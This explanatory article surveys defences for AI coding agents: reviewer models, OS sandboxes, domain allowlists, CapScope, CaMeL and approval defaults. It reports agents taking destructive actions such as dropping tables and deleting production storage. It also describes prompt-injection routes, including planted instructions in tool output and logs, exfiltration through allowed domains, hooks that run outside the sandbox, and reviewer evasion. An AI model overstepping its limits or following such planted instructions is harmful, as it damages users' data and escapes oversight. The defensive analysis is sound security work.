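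In one task, a database migration, the user asked the agent to run `make migrate`, which also dropped three tables. Auto mode's design allowed the command because the user had requested that exact command. Caper's report showed the database file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and its reviewer blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

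The results support the narrow point that a reviewer needs evidence of a command's effects when the command's text doesn't reveal them. The numbers for auto mode shouldn't be taken as the failure rate of Anthropic's product, because the researchers ran Claude Code with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer, instead of Anthropic's models. They also built the hidden-harm tasks to expose the weakness that Caper addresses.

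Caper is probably fast enough for practical use. A typical approval took 3.2 seconds, about the same as a review without the report, and the sandbox added half a second to each command it allowed. The harder problem is that a snapshot can restore only the agent's own container. Caper can't undo a service restart over SSH or the deletion of rows from a remote database, because those changes happen on another machine. With the network disconnected, it can only observe the attempt. Its method would have helped little with the request that deleted PocketOS's storage, since the damage happened at the hosting company.

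An attacker could also write code that behaves well when it detects a sandbox, or spread a harmful change across several innocent-looking commands. Neither set of tasks includes an attacker who adapts to Caper in either of these ways.

In a small step in the same direction, Claude Code now shows its reviewer the project's current Git status before a command that could discard unsaved changes. The status gives some indication of what the command would erase.

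### Protection that works most of the time

When auto mode first appeared in March, Willison objected that defences that use AI are "non-deterministic by nature". A model may allow an action today that it blocked yesterday, and a slight change in wording can alter its decision, whereas a fixed rule always gives the same answer. He wanted his agents to run in a sandbox that limits files and network connections regardless of what a model decides. OpenAI concedes much of this. Trębacz and colleagues report that people and automated attacks misled Auto-review into approving commands, and they don't expect reviewers of this kind ever to offer firm guarantees.

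Human approval isn't deterministic either, and on the available evidence it is often worse than a second model's. Willison's objection therefore supports adding limits that don't rely on a person or model to judge each command, but it is a poor reason to bring back constant approval prompts.

The reviewer's 11% miss rate also matters more for attacks than for accidents, because an attacker can keep trying versions of a command until the reviewer misses one. An agent that makes an honest mistake isn't trying to get past the reviewer, so stopping 89% of such mistakes prevents most of the damage. Researchers have since reported getting code to run despite such a reviewer, as Willison noted in August.

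Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even though its own study found that people miss most dangerous commands. But the testers in that study were working on someone else's project and had nothing at stake, while the person responsible for a production database may know things that appear nowhere in the conversation, such as which server customers are using.

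That knowledge helps only if the person can see what the action will do. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers who inspected the line-by-line changes to their code were less likely to let through destructive commands or changes to production settings. For the request to delete duplicate customers, the person would need to see which rows the query would remove and any orders that would be deleted with them.

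## Which limits hold after the model has been fooled?

A person or a reviewer model can approve a harmful command by mistake. But if the operating system blocks writes to a folder, the command can't write there, no matter who approved it or how persuasive the planted instruction was. Such limits restrict what a hijacked agent can change, reach or steal, though they don't make the agent harder to hijack.

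### How the operating system confines a command

To open a file or a network connection, a program must send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A sandbox adds rules that the kernel applies to each request. According to OpenAI, Codex on a Mac starts commands through Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS, with rules that match the user's chosen mode. On Linux, it uses bubblewrap, which gives a command a restricted view of the computer's files, and seccomp, which limits the requests the command can make to the kernel.

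A command, or any program it starts, gets an error if it tries to change a file outside the workspace. OpenAI gives Git, package managers and test runners as examples of programs a command might start.

A list of "safe" command names is weaker than an operating-system limit, because a name identifies only the program that starts. NVIDIA reports that attackers often reach a restricted tool through an approved one. A rule against changing files outside the workspace applies to every program, so nobody has to list the dangerous ones. NVIDIA expects operating-system limits to make blocking specific commands redundant, though blocking them may still help if the sandbox is misconfigured.

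Some sandboxes don't work for coding agents. Windows includes AppContainer, which isolates apps whose exact needs are known in advance. OpenAI's *Building Codex Windows sandbox* explains that this didn't suit Codex, because Codex may use shells, Git, Python, build tools or any other program it chooses.

### Why an agent shouldn't edit its own settings

A sandboxed command can get around the sandbox by editing a file that another program later runs outside it. Many coding tools support hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain moments, such as when the user sends a message. Settings files can also contain the command that starts a local MCP server. NVIDIA warns that hooks and MCP start-up commands often run outside the sandbox, so a hijacked agent that added either could run code with the user's full rights. If the user shared the project, the hook could affect everyone who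 copied it.

This danger helps explain why Codex keeps its `.codex` and `.agents` folders read-only. If `.git` is a file that points to a folder elsewhere, Codex protects that folder too. NVIDIA wants agents blocked from editing any agent's configuration, wherever it is, with no way for the user to approve the edit in the coding tool. OpenAI's list of protected paths in June 2026 was narrower, so Codex could apparently still edit the settings of other coding tools used in the same project.

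A sandbox also stops protecting the user once someone agrees to bypass it. Anthropic notes that Claude may ask to retry a failed command outside the sandbox, and a person then decides whether to allow it.

Codex's Linux sandbox may not run inside a container such as Docker, because the container can block kernel features the sandbox needs. In that case, OpenAI suggests turning off the sandbox and using the container as the boundary. It warns that a malicious project could still steal anything inside the container, including the user's Codex credentials.

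### Limits on where data can go

Turning off network access keeps a hijacked command from sending data out, but many tasks need some access, for example to download software. Coding tools therefore let users permit particular domains. Anthropic explains that Claude Code routes network traffic from sandboxed commands through a proxy outside the sandbox, which allows connections only to approved domains. The agent can't switch the proxy off from inside the sandbox.

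In Codex, permission to reach `example.com` doesn't cover `api.example.com`, and a rule that blocks a domain always overrides one that allows it. But whoever controls a domain name can change the numeric address it points to. An attacker could do this after Codex's check, so that a permitted name leads to a machine on the user's private network. Codex blocks names that point to private addresses when it checks them, but OpenAI says this reduces the risk without eliminating it. Users who expect such attacks need a firewall that controls the connection itself.

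Looking up a domain name can also leak data, because the agent chooses the text of the name. NVIDIA recommends sending lookups only to designated, trusted servers.

An attacker may also be able to use a permitted domain, which is a more basic problem. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist* gives the example of Google's document site, which a company might permit so that its agent can read shared files. The same domain hosts forms that anyone can create and that accept data through a web address. Similarly, a rule that permits every address at a cloud storage provider covers storage an attacker rents as well as the company's own.

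An attacker with an account on an approved service can have data sent out through it, even if the service has no public forms. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case* describes how a planted instruction can supply the attacker's login details and have the agent upload files to that account. The proxy would record a connection to an approved service. PromptArmor is a security company and has an interest in such warnings, but the weakness exists because a domain list doesn't check whose account receives the data.

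Limiting Codex cloud to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, an option described in OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, doesn't fully close this route. These requests normally fetch data, but a GET request can still carry data in its address, as in PromptArmor's form example.

A firewall has to leave some connections open for the agent to do its job. GitHub uses one to limit its Copilot coding agent, partly because malicious instructions could make the agent leak code, but the firewall always allows the hosts that Copilot uses to interact with GitHub. The account's permissions determine what the agent can publish there, so a list of allowed domains works best alongside an account with few permissions.

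### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional mode that places similar limits on a chat assistant. OpenAI launched the mode for organisations in February and began offering it to personal accounts in June. It originally intended the mode for people such as executives and security staff at prominent organisations.

In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can browse only pages that OpenAI has already stored, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The mode also restricts other features through which data could leave. It turns off Agent Mode, Deep Research and file downloads, and ChatGPT may not display images in ordinary responses.

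OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* states that the setting doesn't keep planted instructions out of the conversation. A stored web page or uploaded file can still contain instructions that make the model's answer wrong.

Connected apps are another gap. On personal accounts, the mode blocks live access and changes made through apps when they conflict with its protections. In workspaces that an organisation manages, administrators choose which apps and actions remain available. OpenAI advises them not to let an app write anything an attacker could see. It rates reading from a trusted app as less risky, although the app could still supply the private data an attacker wants.

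Turning on Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT does not change network access in Codex, so users have to set the coding agent's limits separately.

Willison (2026) welcomed the mode because it blocks the route for sending out stolen data, one part of the lethal trifecta, without relying on an AI system to judge each request. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker. OpenAI says most users don't need the mode, which is consistent with Willison's inference because few users may face such an attacker. In the February announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address the risks of some network features.

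### Secrets and disposable machines

NVIDIA recommends secret injection, in which other software supplies a credential when a task needs it, instead of storing it in settings the agent can read. In one common design, the agent sends a request without a password, and a program outside the sandbox adds the password before forwarding the request. A hijacked agent can't leak a password it never receives, but it can still send harmful requests through that program, so the account that the password unlocks needs narrow permissions too.

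Short-lived credentials limit the damage if one leaks. Cline's npm token still worked about two weeks after the signs of tampering. A token that expired within an hour would probably have been useless by then. But an hour is enough time for an automated attack, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

Starting each task in a fresh container or virtual machine limits the damage a hijacked agent can do. The agent won't find passwords or code from earlier tasks, and deleting the machine afterwards removes any altered files. Deletion doesn't help with data that has already leaked from the machine.

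NVIDIA's security testers combine these measures in a checklist based on attacks they have seen in practice.

| Control | NVIDIA's rating | What it makes harder for a hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|
| Block connections except to known, trusted places | Required | Sending data out or giving an attacker remote control |
| Block writes outside the workspace | Required | Altering a start-up file that the user's own shell will run |
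| Block edits to agent settings and extensions | Required | Adding a command that later runs outside the sandbox |
| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | Finding SSH keys and other projects |
| Sandbox the whole code editor and everything it starts | Recommended | Escaping through a hook or a local MCP server |
| Run the sandbox on its own kernel, in a virtual machine | Recommended | Escaping through a flaw in the computer's main kernel |
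| Ask about each exception every time | Recommended | Reusing an approval that the user gave for something else |
| Supply secrets through separate software | Recommended | Copying passwords and access keys |
| Replace or clean the sandbox regularly | Recommended | Collecting code and secrets from earlier tasks |

The required controls depend on each other. If an agent can edit a start-up file, the user's shell may later run the attacker's command with full network access. If the network is open, the agent can leak the project's code without changing any files.

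NVIDIA recommends refusing everything outside the normal limits, but letting a user approve individual exceptions when a task needs them. Given how many dangerous commands Anthropic's testers approved, user approval would be a weak safeguard by itself. NVIDIA also recommends a company-wide list of critical files that no user can unlock, so a careless approval can't expose them.

### CapScope gives each agent its own permissions

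A sandbox usually applies one set of limits to a whole session, so an agent that has to edit source code can edit all the code in the workspace, including files unrelated to its task. CapScope, a research harness by Bouras and colleagues, is meant to set narrower limits for each task and for each agent working on it.

Before any agent opens a file, a separate model reads the user's request and the names of the project's files. It predicts which files the task will need to read or change and which commands it will need to run. Ordinary software checks this prediction and sets it as the upper limit for the task. An instruction planted in a file can't influence the prediction, because the model hasn't read the file's contents.

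CapScope stores each permission as a pair (e, φ), where e is a kind of effect (reading, writing or executing) and φ is a test of its scope. Agent i has a set of permissions Σᵢ. It can call tool t with arguments a only if:

∃(e, φ) ∈ Σᵢ : eff(t) = e ∧ φ(a)

The agent must have permission for each kind of effect on each file or command. When it gives work to a subagent, the subagent's permissions must also fit within the task's upper limit. The model can propose tool calls, but it can't edit the stored permissions.

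Suppose an agent has to fix a failing login test. It asks one subagent, the runner, to run the tests and another, the patcher, to edit the code. The test output contains a planted instruction to add a new signing key to an ordinary source file. The runner may try to make the change, but it has no permission to write to files. A policy shared by both subagents would have to allow the write, because the patcher needs to edit source code.

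Bouras and colleagues tested this arrangement on five small Python repairs. They planted instructions in five places, including documentation, code comments and test output, and ran each combination three times under each of four sets of permissions, for a total of 300 runs. Every run used the same model, qwen3.5-flash.

| Permissions | Attacks that succeeded | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
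| No added limits | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| One fixed list of forbidden files and commands | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy written for the task and shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list barely helped because the attacks used ordinary project actions that nobody had thought to forbid. CapScope did little to keep the model from being fooled. The model still proposed the attacker's action in 34 of the 75 runs with CapScope, but the harness blocked it in nearly all of them.

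All three successful attacks came through `AGENTS.md`, a file of project instructions that the agent loads automatically. According to the researchers, an attack can still work if a permission is broader than the job requires, or if planted text influences the job description that the main agent writes for a subagent, because the subagent may then receive a permission the attacker wants. In both cases, the action has to fall within the task's upper limit.

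CapScope completed four fewer repairs than the agents with no added limits. In two of its seven failures, the initial prediction left out a file the patcher needed to edit. In two others, the runner proposed the right edit, but it never reached the patcher. The remaining three runs had working code but reached the time limit. Agents may have spent much of the extra time retrying actions that the harness had blocked, and a user could have stopped these retries sooner.

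These results are promising for small repairs, but predicting the permissions for a large migration may be much harder. The researchers also tested only one model and no attacks adapted to CapScope. CapScope doesn't replace a sandbox, because it doesn't control what a permitted test program runs or stop permitted search commands from reading files outside an agent's assigned folders.

### CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the planner

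CapScope lets an agent read a planted instruction and then blocks the resulting action. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, instead keeps such text away from the model that chooses the actions. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that CaMeL builds on his 2023 proposal to split an assistant into two models. The planner sees the user's request and decides which tools to use, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text.

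Separating the models isn't enough. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and says Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planner correctly decides to read the notes, find the address and send the document. But an instruction planted in the notes could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the assistant would then send the document to the attacker.

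CaMeL has the planner write its steps as a short program in a restricted form of Python. Separate software runs the program and tracks where each value came from and who may read it. In this example, it records that the address came from the notes. A policy can then allow the email if the user already trusts that recipient, and otherwise require the user's approval. Someone has to write and maintain those policies, and the CaMeL paper acknowledges that users may tire of being asked.

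The software checks a policy only when the program reaches the relevant step, by which time earlier steps may have changed something. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. One of their rules is:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

Here, AG means "at every point on every possible path through the plan". The plan may send money only if neither the recipient nor the amount depends on untrusted data. If the check finds a path that breaks a rule, the planner gets a description of that path and can write a new plan.

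*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), the most recent test of CaMeL, applied it to groups of agents that give each other work. With 949 attack attempts on each of five models, the average success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it. The researchers turned on no policies about where data could go, so CaMeL's protection in this test came from the separation alone.

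The attacks that still worked passed from one agent to another. In one demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, a workplace messaging service. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address as well. The main agent kept to its plan, but it included the summary in its message to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole message as a trusted request and sent the email too.

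Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents send instructions and untrusted data separately, after which no attack succeeded. But most of the improvement came from older models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1, but only 1.5% of the time on Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5. The attacks came from a fixed set, so the test is weak evidence of how much CaMeL would help a strong model against an attacker who adapts.

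CaMeL also made the agents less capable. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Separating instructions from data between agents lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. The planner has to write code that handles each tool's output before seeing any of it, so the researchers first had to describe the exact format of every output.

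CaMeL reduces performance more when an agent has to observe its environment before choosing an action. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner had to prepare for many possible situations in advance, and its plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about four in an earlier test with simpler tools. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

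An attacker can also influence which branch of the plan the agent takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. If the plan includes a step for closing cookie notices, an advertisement that imitates one could lead the agent to a malicious site. The attacker can't add a step to the plan, but an existing step may be enough to cause harm.

### Applying the limits to the SSH request

Suppose the user has allowed the SSH connection so the agent can restart the web service, and an attacker then hijacks the agent through text planted in the server's output. Some limits still apply on the server, while others protect only the laptop.

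| Limit | Effect on the laptop | Effect on the server |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on the laptop | Restricts local files and programs | None once the agent has connected |
| Laptop network list that permits only this server | Blocks direct connections elsewhere | None, because the server has its own network connection |
| SSH key held by a program outside the sandbox | Prevents the agent from copying the key | The agent can still use the key through that program |
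| Login that expires after an hour | Makes a stolen login useless later | Limits new logins but doesn't undo changes |
| Disposable machine in place of the laptop | Keeps the user's other files and keys away from the agent | None |
| SSH key restricted to the restart command | None | Allows only the restart |
| Server account with few rights | None | Limits which files and services the agent can change |
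| Firewall on the server's outgoing traffic | None | Makes it harder to send data directly to an attacker |

The restricted key would contain this attack best. A hijacked agent could restart the service repeatedly and inconvenience customers, but it couldn't read the configuration file or delete data. If the job needs a shell, the server account's rights and the outgoing firewall matter most. Without that firewall, the agent could send customer data from the server to an attacker, bypassing the laptop's network list. It could also copy local files to the server and send them on from there.

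CapScope could check the SSH command before it left the laptop. But it matches only the beginning of a command, so permission to run SSH with this server's name would cover any remote command that followed. To prevent that, the permission would have to include the restart command as well as the server's name, and a restricted key on the server would still be safer.

CaMeL suits the simple restart because the planner can write both the restart and the status check before it reads anything from the server, so text in the status report couldn't add another command. CaMeL would help much less if the user asked why the service kept crashing, because each command would depend on what the last one found. The logs of a public website also contain text from strangers. The user could give the agent a copy of the logs on a machine with no key to the server. That would keep a hijacked agent off the server,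 but the user would still have to judge any repair it suggested.

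## What do cautious defaults cost, and when can they be relaxed?

An approval prompt takes a few seconds to answer if the user is at the keyboard, but it can leave the agent waiting all night if they aren't. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, 720 needed a decision. At ten seconds each, a person would spend two hours answering them. Anthropic reports that Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, runs research agents overnight and reviews their code changes in the morning. If those agents stopped at their first prompt, Nuro would have no changes to review.

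Salerno and colleagues interviewed a programmer who complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the point of working faster. Of the 107 people who answered their survey's questions about permissions, 20.6% approved requests by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. But 22.4% refused to give blanket permission and preferred a prompt each time, so a looser default would remove prompts they want.

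Cutting the number of prompts doesn't always save time. In Yan's experiment, standing rules reduced the average from 18 prompts to about 11, but total supervision time was not reliably lower once Yan included the time people spent writing the rules. The simulated day had only 18 actions, so someone who kept the same rules for a month might save time overall.

Restrictions can also block legitimate work. In their makers' own tests, reviewer models wrongly blocked less than 1% of actions. Stricter research designs interfered more with work, since CapScope slowed agents down and CaMeL left more tasks unfinished. Reviewer models also use extra computing for each check. Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for this when it announced the new default, while OpenAI warns that automatic review can add to a user's Codex usage.

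### How users get rid of the prompts

According to Anthropic, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users in June 2026 had a rule letting some shell commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed everything run through a program such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It doesn't specify whether "users" here means all active users or only those with a rule. If it means all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one.

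Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point skipped permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. Some of the 25% of interactive sessions that started with checks bypassed may have been reasonably safe, such as those run in a disposable container with no secrets. Anthropic's figures don't separate these from sessions on a laptop containing SSH keys.

According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing checks entirely. The independent paper *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives a similar reason, that the alternative is "answering hundreds of prompts per session". Its evidence comes from reports of problems, so it helps explain why people bypass checks but can't show how often doing so ends badly.

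A broad rule can also outlast the reason for it. Auto mode suspends such rules but leaves them in the settings file, and they apply again when the user switches to another mode. If someone once allowed every Python command and then switches from auto mode to Manual mode to be more careful, those commands would run without a check by a person or a reviewer model.

### Does auto mode make developers more productive?

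Anthropic says that among its Team and Enterprise customers, developers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). It doesn't explain how it measured this or say whether it compared these developers with their colleagues or with their own earlier work.

If the comparison was with colleagues, the difference could come from who chose auto mode. For example, a company might have 60 developers who each ship ten changes a week and another 60 who each ship five. Suppose 40 of the faster developers and 20 of the slower ones turn on auto mode, and it has no effect on anyone's speed. The 60 users would still ship 500 changes a week, 25% more than the 400 shipped by the 60 non-users.

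A comparison with earlier work would have a different problem, because other things changed during the same months. For example, Anthropic released a new model in July, and developers may have become better at using agents.

More changes don't necessarily benefit the company either. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of respondents had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produced. A better test would be to turn on auto mode for randomly chosen teams, then compare them with the other teams on how much of their work was still in use a few months later and how long colleagues had spent reviewing it.

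It is still plausible that fewer interruptions help, especially on long tasks. The 25% figure just doesn't establish how much.

### The dispute over strict defaults

The argument for a strict default is that many people never change their settings. If 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed checks or silenced a shell prompt at least once, up to 38% were still relying on the original prompts. The exposed Supabase databases, where some developers had left row-level security off, show the risk of relying on such people to turn protection on.

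Critics of strict defaults, including Anthropic, argue that constant approval prompts lead people to turn off all protection. For example, if a quarter of sessions bypass every check and dangerous commands are equally common in all sessions, approval prompts can stop at most 75% of those commands, even if the other users judge every command correctly. A reviewer model that stayed on in every session would do better if it caught more than 75% of them.

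Claude Code's reviewer missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's tester study, but its miss rate in other tests ranged from 6% to 81%. Some people would also bypass a reviewer model, and dangerous commands may be more common in some sessions than in others. The calculation supports a looser default only if the reviewer is good and most people leave it on.

Codex users can turn off approval prompts and keep the sandbox. Commands that would have needed permission to leave the sandbox then fail. This avoids interruptions while the sandbox still enforces its limits, though some tasks will stop unfinished. People who remove the sandbox because they are tired of prompts give up more protection than they need to.

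A randomised trial could largely settle the dispute. An assistant's maker would randomly assign new users to one of three defaults, in which a person reviews commands, a model reviews them, or they run in a sandbox without prompts. Over several months, it would measure serious harm from actions users hadn't requested, how much work was completed, and how many users turned off their protection. It would need to report results separately for users who never changed a setting, because an average across all users could hide harm to them.

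Anthropic would have a strong case for the looser defaults if they kept more people protected without increasing harm to those who never changed a setting. The stricter default would be better if people who bypassed checks kept doing so under the looser ones while everyone else was harmed more.

Such a trial would have to be very large. Suppose serious harm occurs in 1 session in 10,000 under one default and in half as many under another. The approximate number of sessions needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical standard, is:

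n ≈ 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of harm, so n is about 470,000. The number needed in practice would be higher, because sessions by the same user resemble each other. Only the makers have that many sessions to study.

Anthropic may already have useful data, because Team users got the auto default about six weeks before Enterprise users. It could compare how the share of bypassed sessions changed in each group. This would be weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because Team and Enterprise customers differ, but better than comparing people who chose their own mode.

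### Who can change a default

Users, administrators and makers each control part of a default.

| Who | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| User | Switches mode during a session and writes rules for particular commands | Sets the sandbox and the approval policy separately |
| Organisation's administrator | Sets a default for everyone or turns auto mode off | Limits which settings and reviewers users may choose, and can replace part of the reviewer's policy |
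| Maker | Chooses how new sessions start and what the reviewer blocks | Chooses the starting settings and writes the standard reviewer policy |

The maker's default protections matter most for people who work alone and never open the settings. In a company, an administrator can change those protections for everyone at once. Garner Health, for example, used managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees.

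Leaving the choice to each developer produces very uneven protection. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, while the kind of work explained 2.1%. Developers who gave agents more freedom were no more likely to use additional safeguards. The researchers recommend that teams agree which actions can proceed freely, which need approval, and who checks the effects.

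An administrator usually knows more than a developer about what a database account can reach and whether the backups work, though the developer knows more about the current task. So it makes sense for the administrator to set firm limits and for developers to choose more cautious settings within them when a task calls for it.

### What official guidance recommends

*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, guidance from the software security foundation OWASP, traces damaging actions to three causes: tools that do too much, excessive permissions, and actions that nobody independently checks. It advises developers to avoid open-ended tools such as a shell where possible. An application that only needs to write files, for example, should have a file-writing tool instead. For databases, it recommends enforcing limits through the account's own permissions.

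OWASP recommends human approval for high-impact actions. In its example, an assistant that summarises email can draft a reply, but the user presses "send". OWASP says logging and rate limits can reduce damage but don't prevent it.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is more cautious. It tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US released the guidance on 1 May, according to CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency.

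The guidance still calls for approval before actions such as resetting a system, sending data out of a network or deleting critical records. These checkpoints help stop an agent with a low-risk job from moving into riskier work. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. When uncertain, the agent should by default stop and ask a person.

Neither document recommends asking for approval before every command. The Australian guidance proposes giving agents more autonomy in stages and withdrawing it after failures. In a July statement, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again called for approval points for higher-risk activities. This approach fits the survey by Wu and colleagues, in which 65% of developers wanted an agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

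### Conditions for relaxing a default

A user or administrator can remove prompts for a job with more confidence when these conditions hold:

- The agent reads nothing that an outsider could have written.
- Its credentials allow only what the job needs.
- Someone can reverse its changes and has tested the method.
- It can send data only to places the job requires.
- It can't alter its own logs, and someone reads them.

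Few useful jobs meet all five conditions, and the conditions protect against different harms. For example, backups don't prevent leaks, and blocking network access doesn't stop an assistant from deleting a table. A sensible rule is to identify the worst permitted action and check that at least one firm limit covers it.

Developers already apply some of these conditions informally. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access, 82.2% were more willing when the agent ran in a controlled or isolated environment, and 81.3% when its access had clear bounds. They may be too confident in read-only access, since a read-only agent can still leak data.

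Logging is the condition most likely to go unmet in practice. Only 20% of respondents in the survey by Wu and colleagues logged or audited what their agents did. Codex can export a record of approval decisions and tool results to a company's monitoring system, but OpenAI says this is off by default. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns that agents' logs can be huge and repetitive, and that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

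Limiting how fast an agent can change records makes slow log review less dangerous. If an agent can change at most r records an hour and someone checks the log every T hours, a fault can affect at most r × T records before the next check. With 20 changes an hour and a check every eight hours, that is 160 records. The limit helps only if the company can tolerate and repair 160 wrong records.

### Three decisions

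The table applies the conditions to reading server logs over SSH, querying a copy of production data, and changing the production data itself.

| Condition | Server logs over SSH | Copy of production data | Production data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No untrusted content | Fails for a public website | Fails if the copy includes customers' text | Usually fails |
| Limited credentials | Possible with a restricted key | Possible with an account that exists only on the copy | Only partly, because the job requires permission to make changes |
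| Reversible effects | Reading changes nothing, but a leak is permanent | Changes are reversible, but leaks aren't | Depends on tested backups and how quickly someone notices |
| Restricted outbound access | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Logs someone reads | Needed to spot attempts at other commands | Useful for spotting unusual queries | Essential |

Even an assistant that only reads server logs can encounter text written by an attacker. A public web server usually records the web address each visitor requests and the browser name the visitor's software sends. The visitor can choose both, so a stranger may be able to plant an instruction in the log without an account.

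The user can drop the approval prompts if the SSH key only allows the agent to print recent log lines and the agent can't connect to anything but that server. The agent shouldn't have access to any other secrets, because the logs may already contain personal details or access tokens. With an ordinary SSH key, the user should keep the prompts or give the agent a copy of the logs instead. Either way, the agent should need separate permission to act on what it reads.

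**Querying a copy of production data** is the best candidate for a relaxed default. The agent can run any query, even one that deletes rows, if the copy is easy to replace and the agent's account works only on the copy. The production database should reject that account's password, so that the agent can't damage production data by mistaking it for the copy.

Data in the copy can still be stolen, so the owner should remove personal details and secrets from it or keep the agent from sending anything out, including in replies to strangers.

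**Changing production data** should normally require a person's approval. For the request to delete duplicate customers, the agent could develop the query on a copy of the database and list the customers and orders it would affect. After someone approves the list, ordinary software could run that exact query on the production database inside a transaction and make the change permanent only if the affected rows match the list. The company should also have a recent backup that it has successfully restored.

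A company could relax this rule for a narrow, repetitive change, such as correcting the format of customers' postcodes. The agent would use a fixed operation that can change only that field, saves the old value and has an hourly limit. Even a hijacked agent could not then delete a customer's record, and staff could restore the old postcodes.
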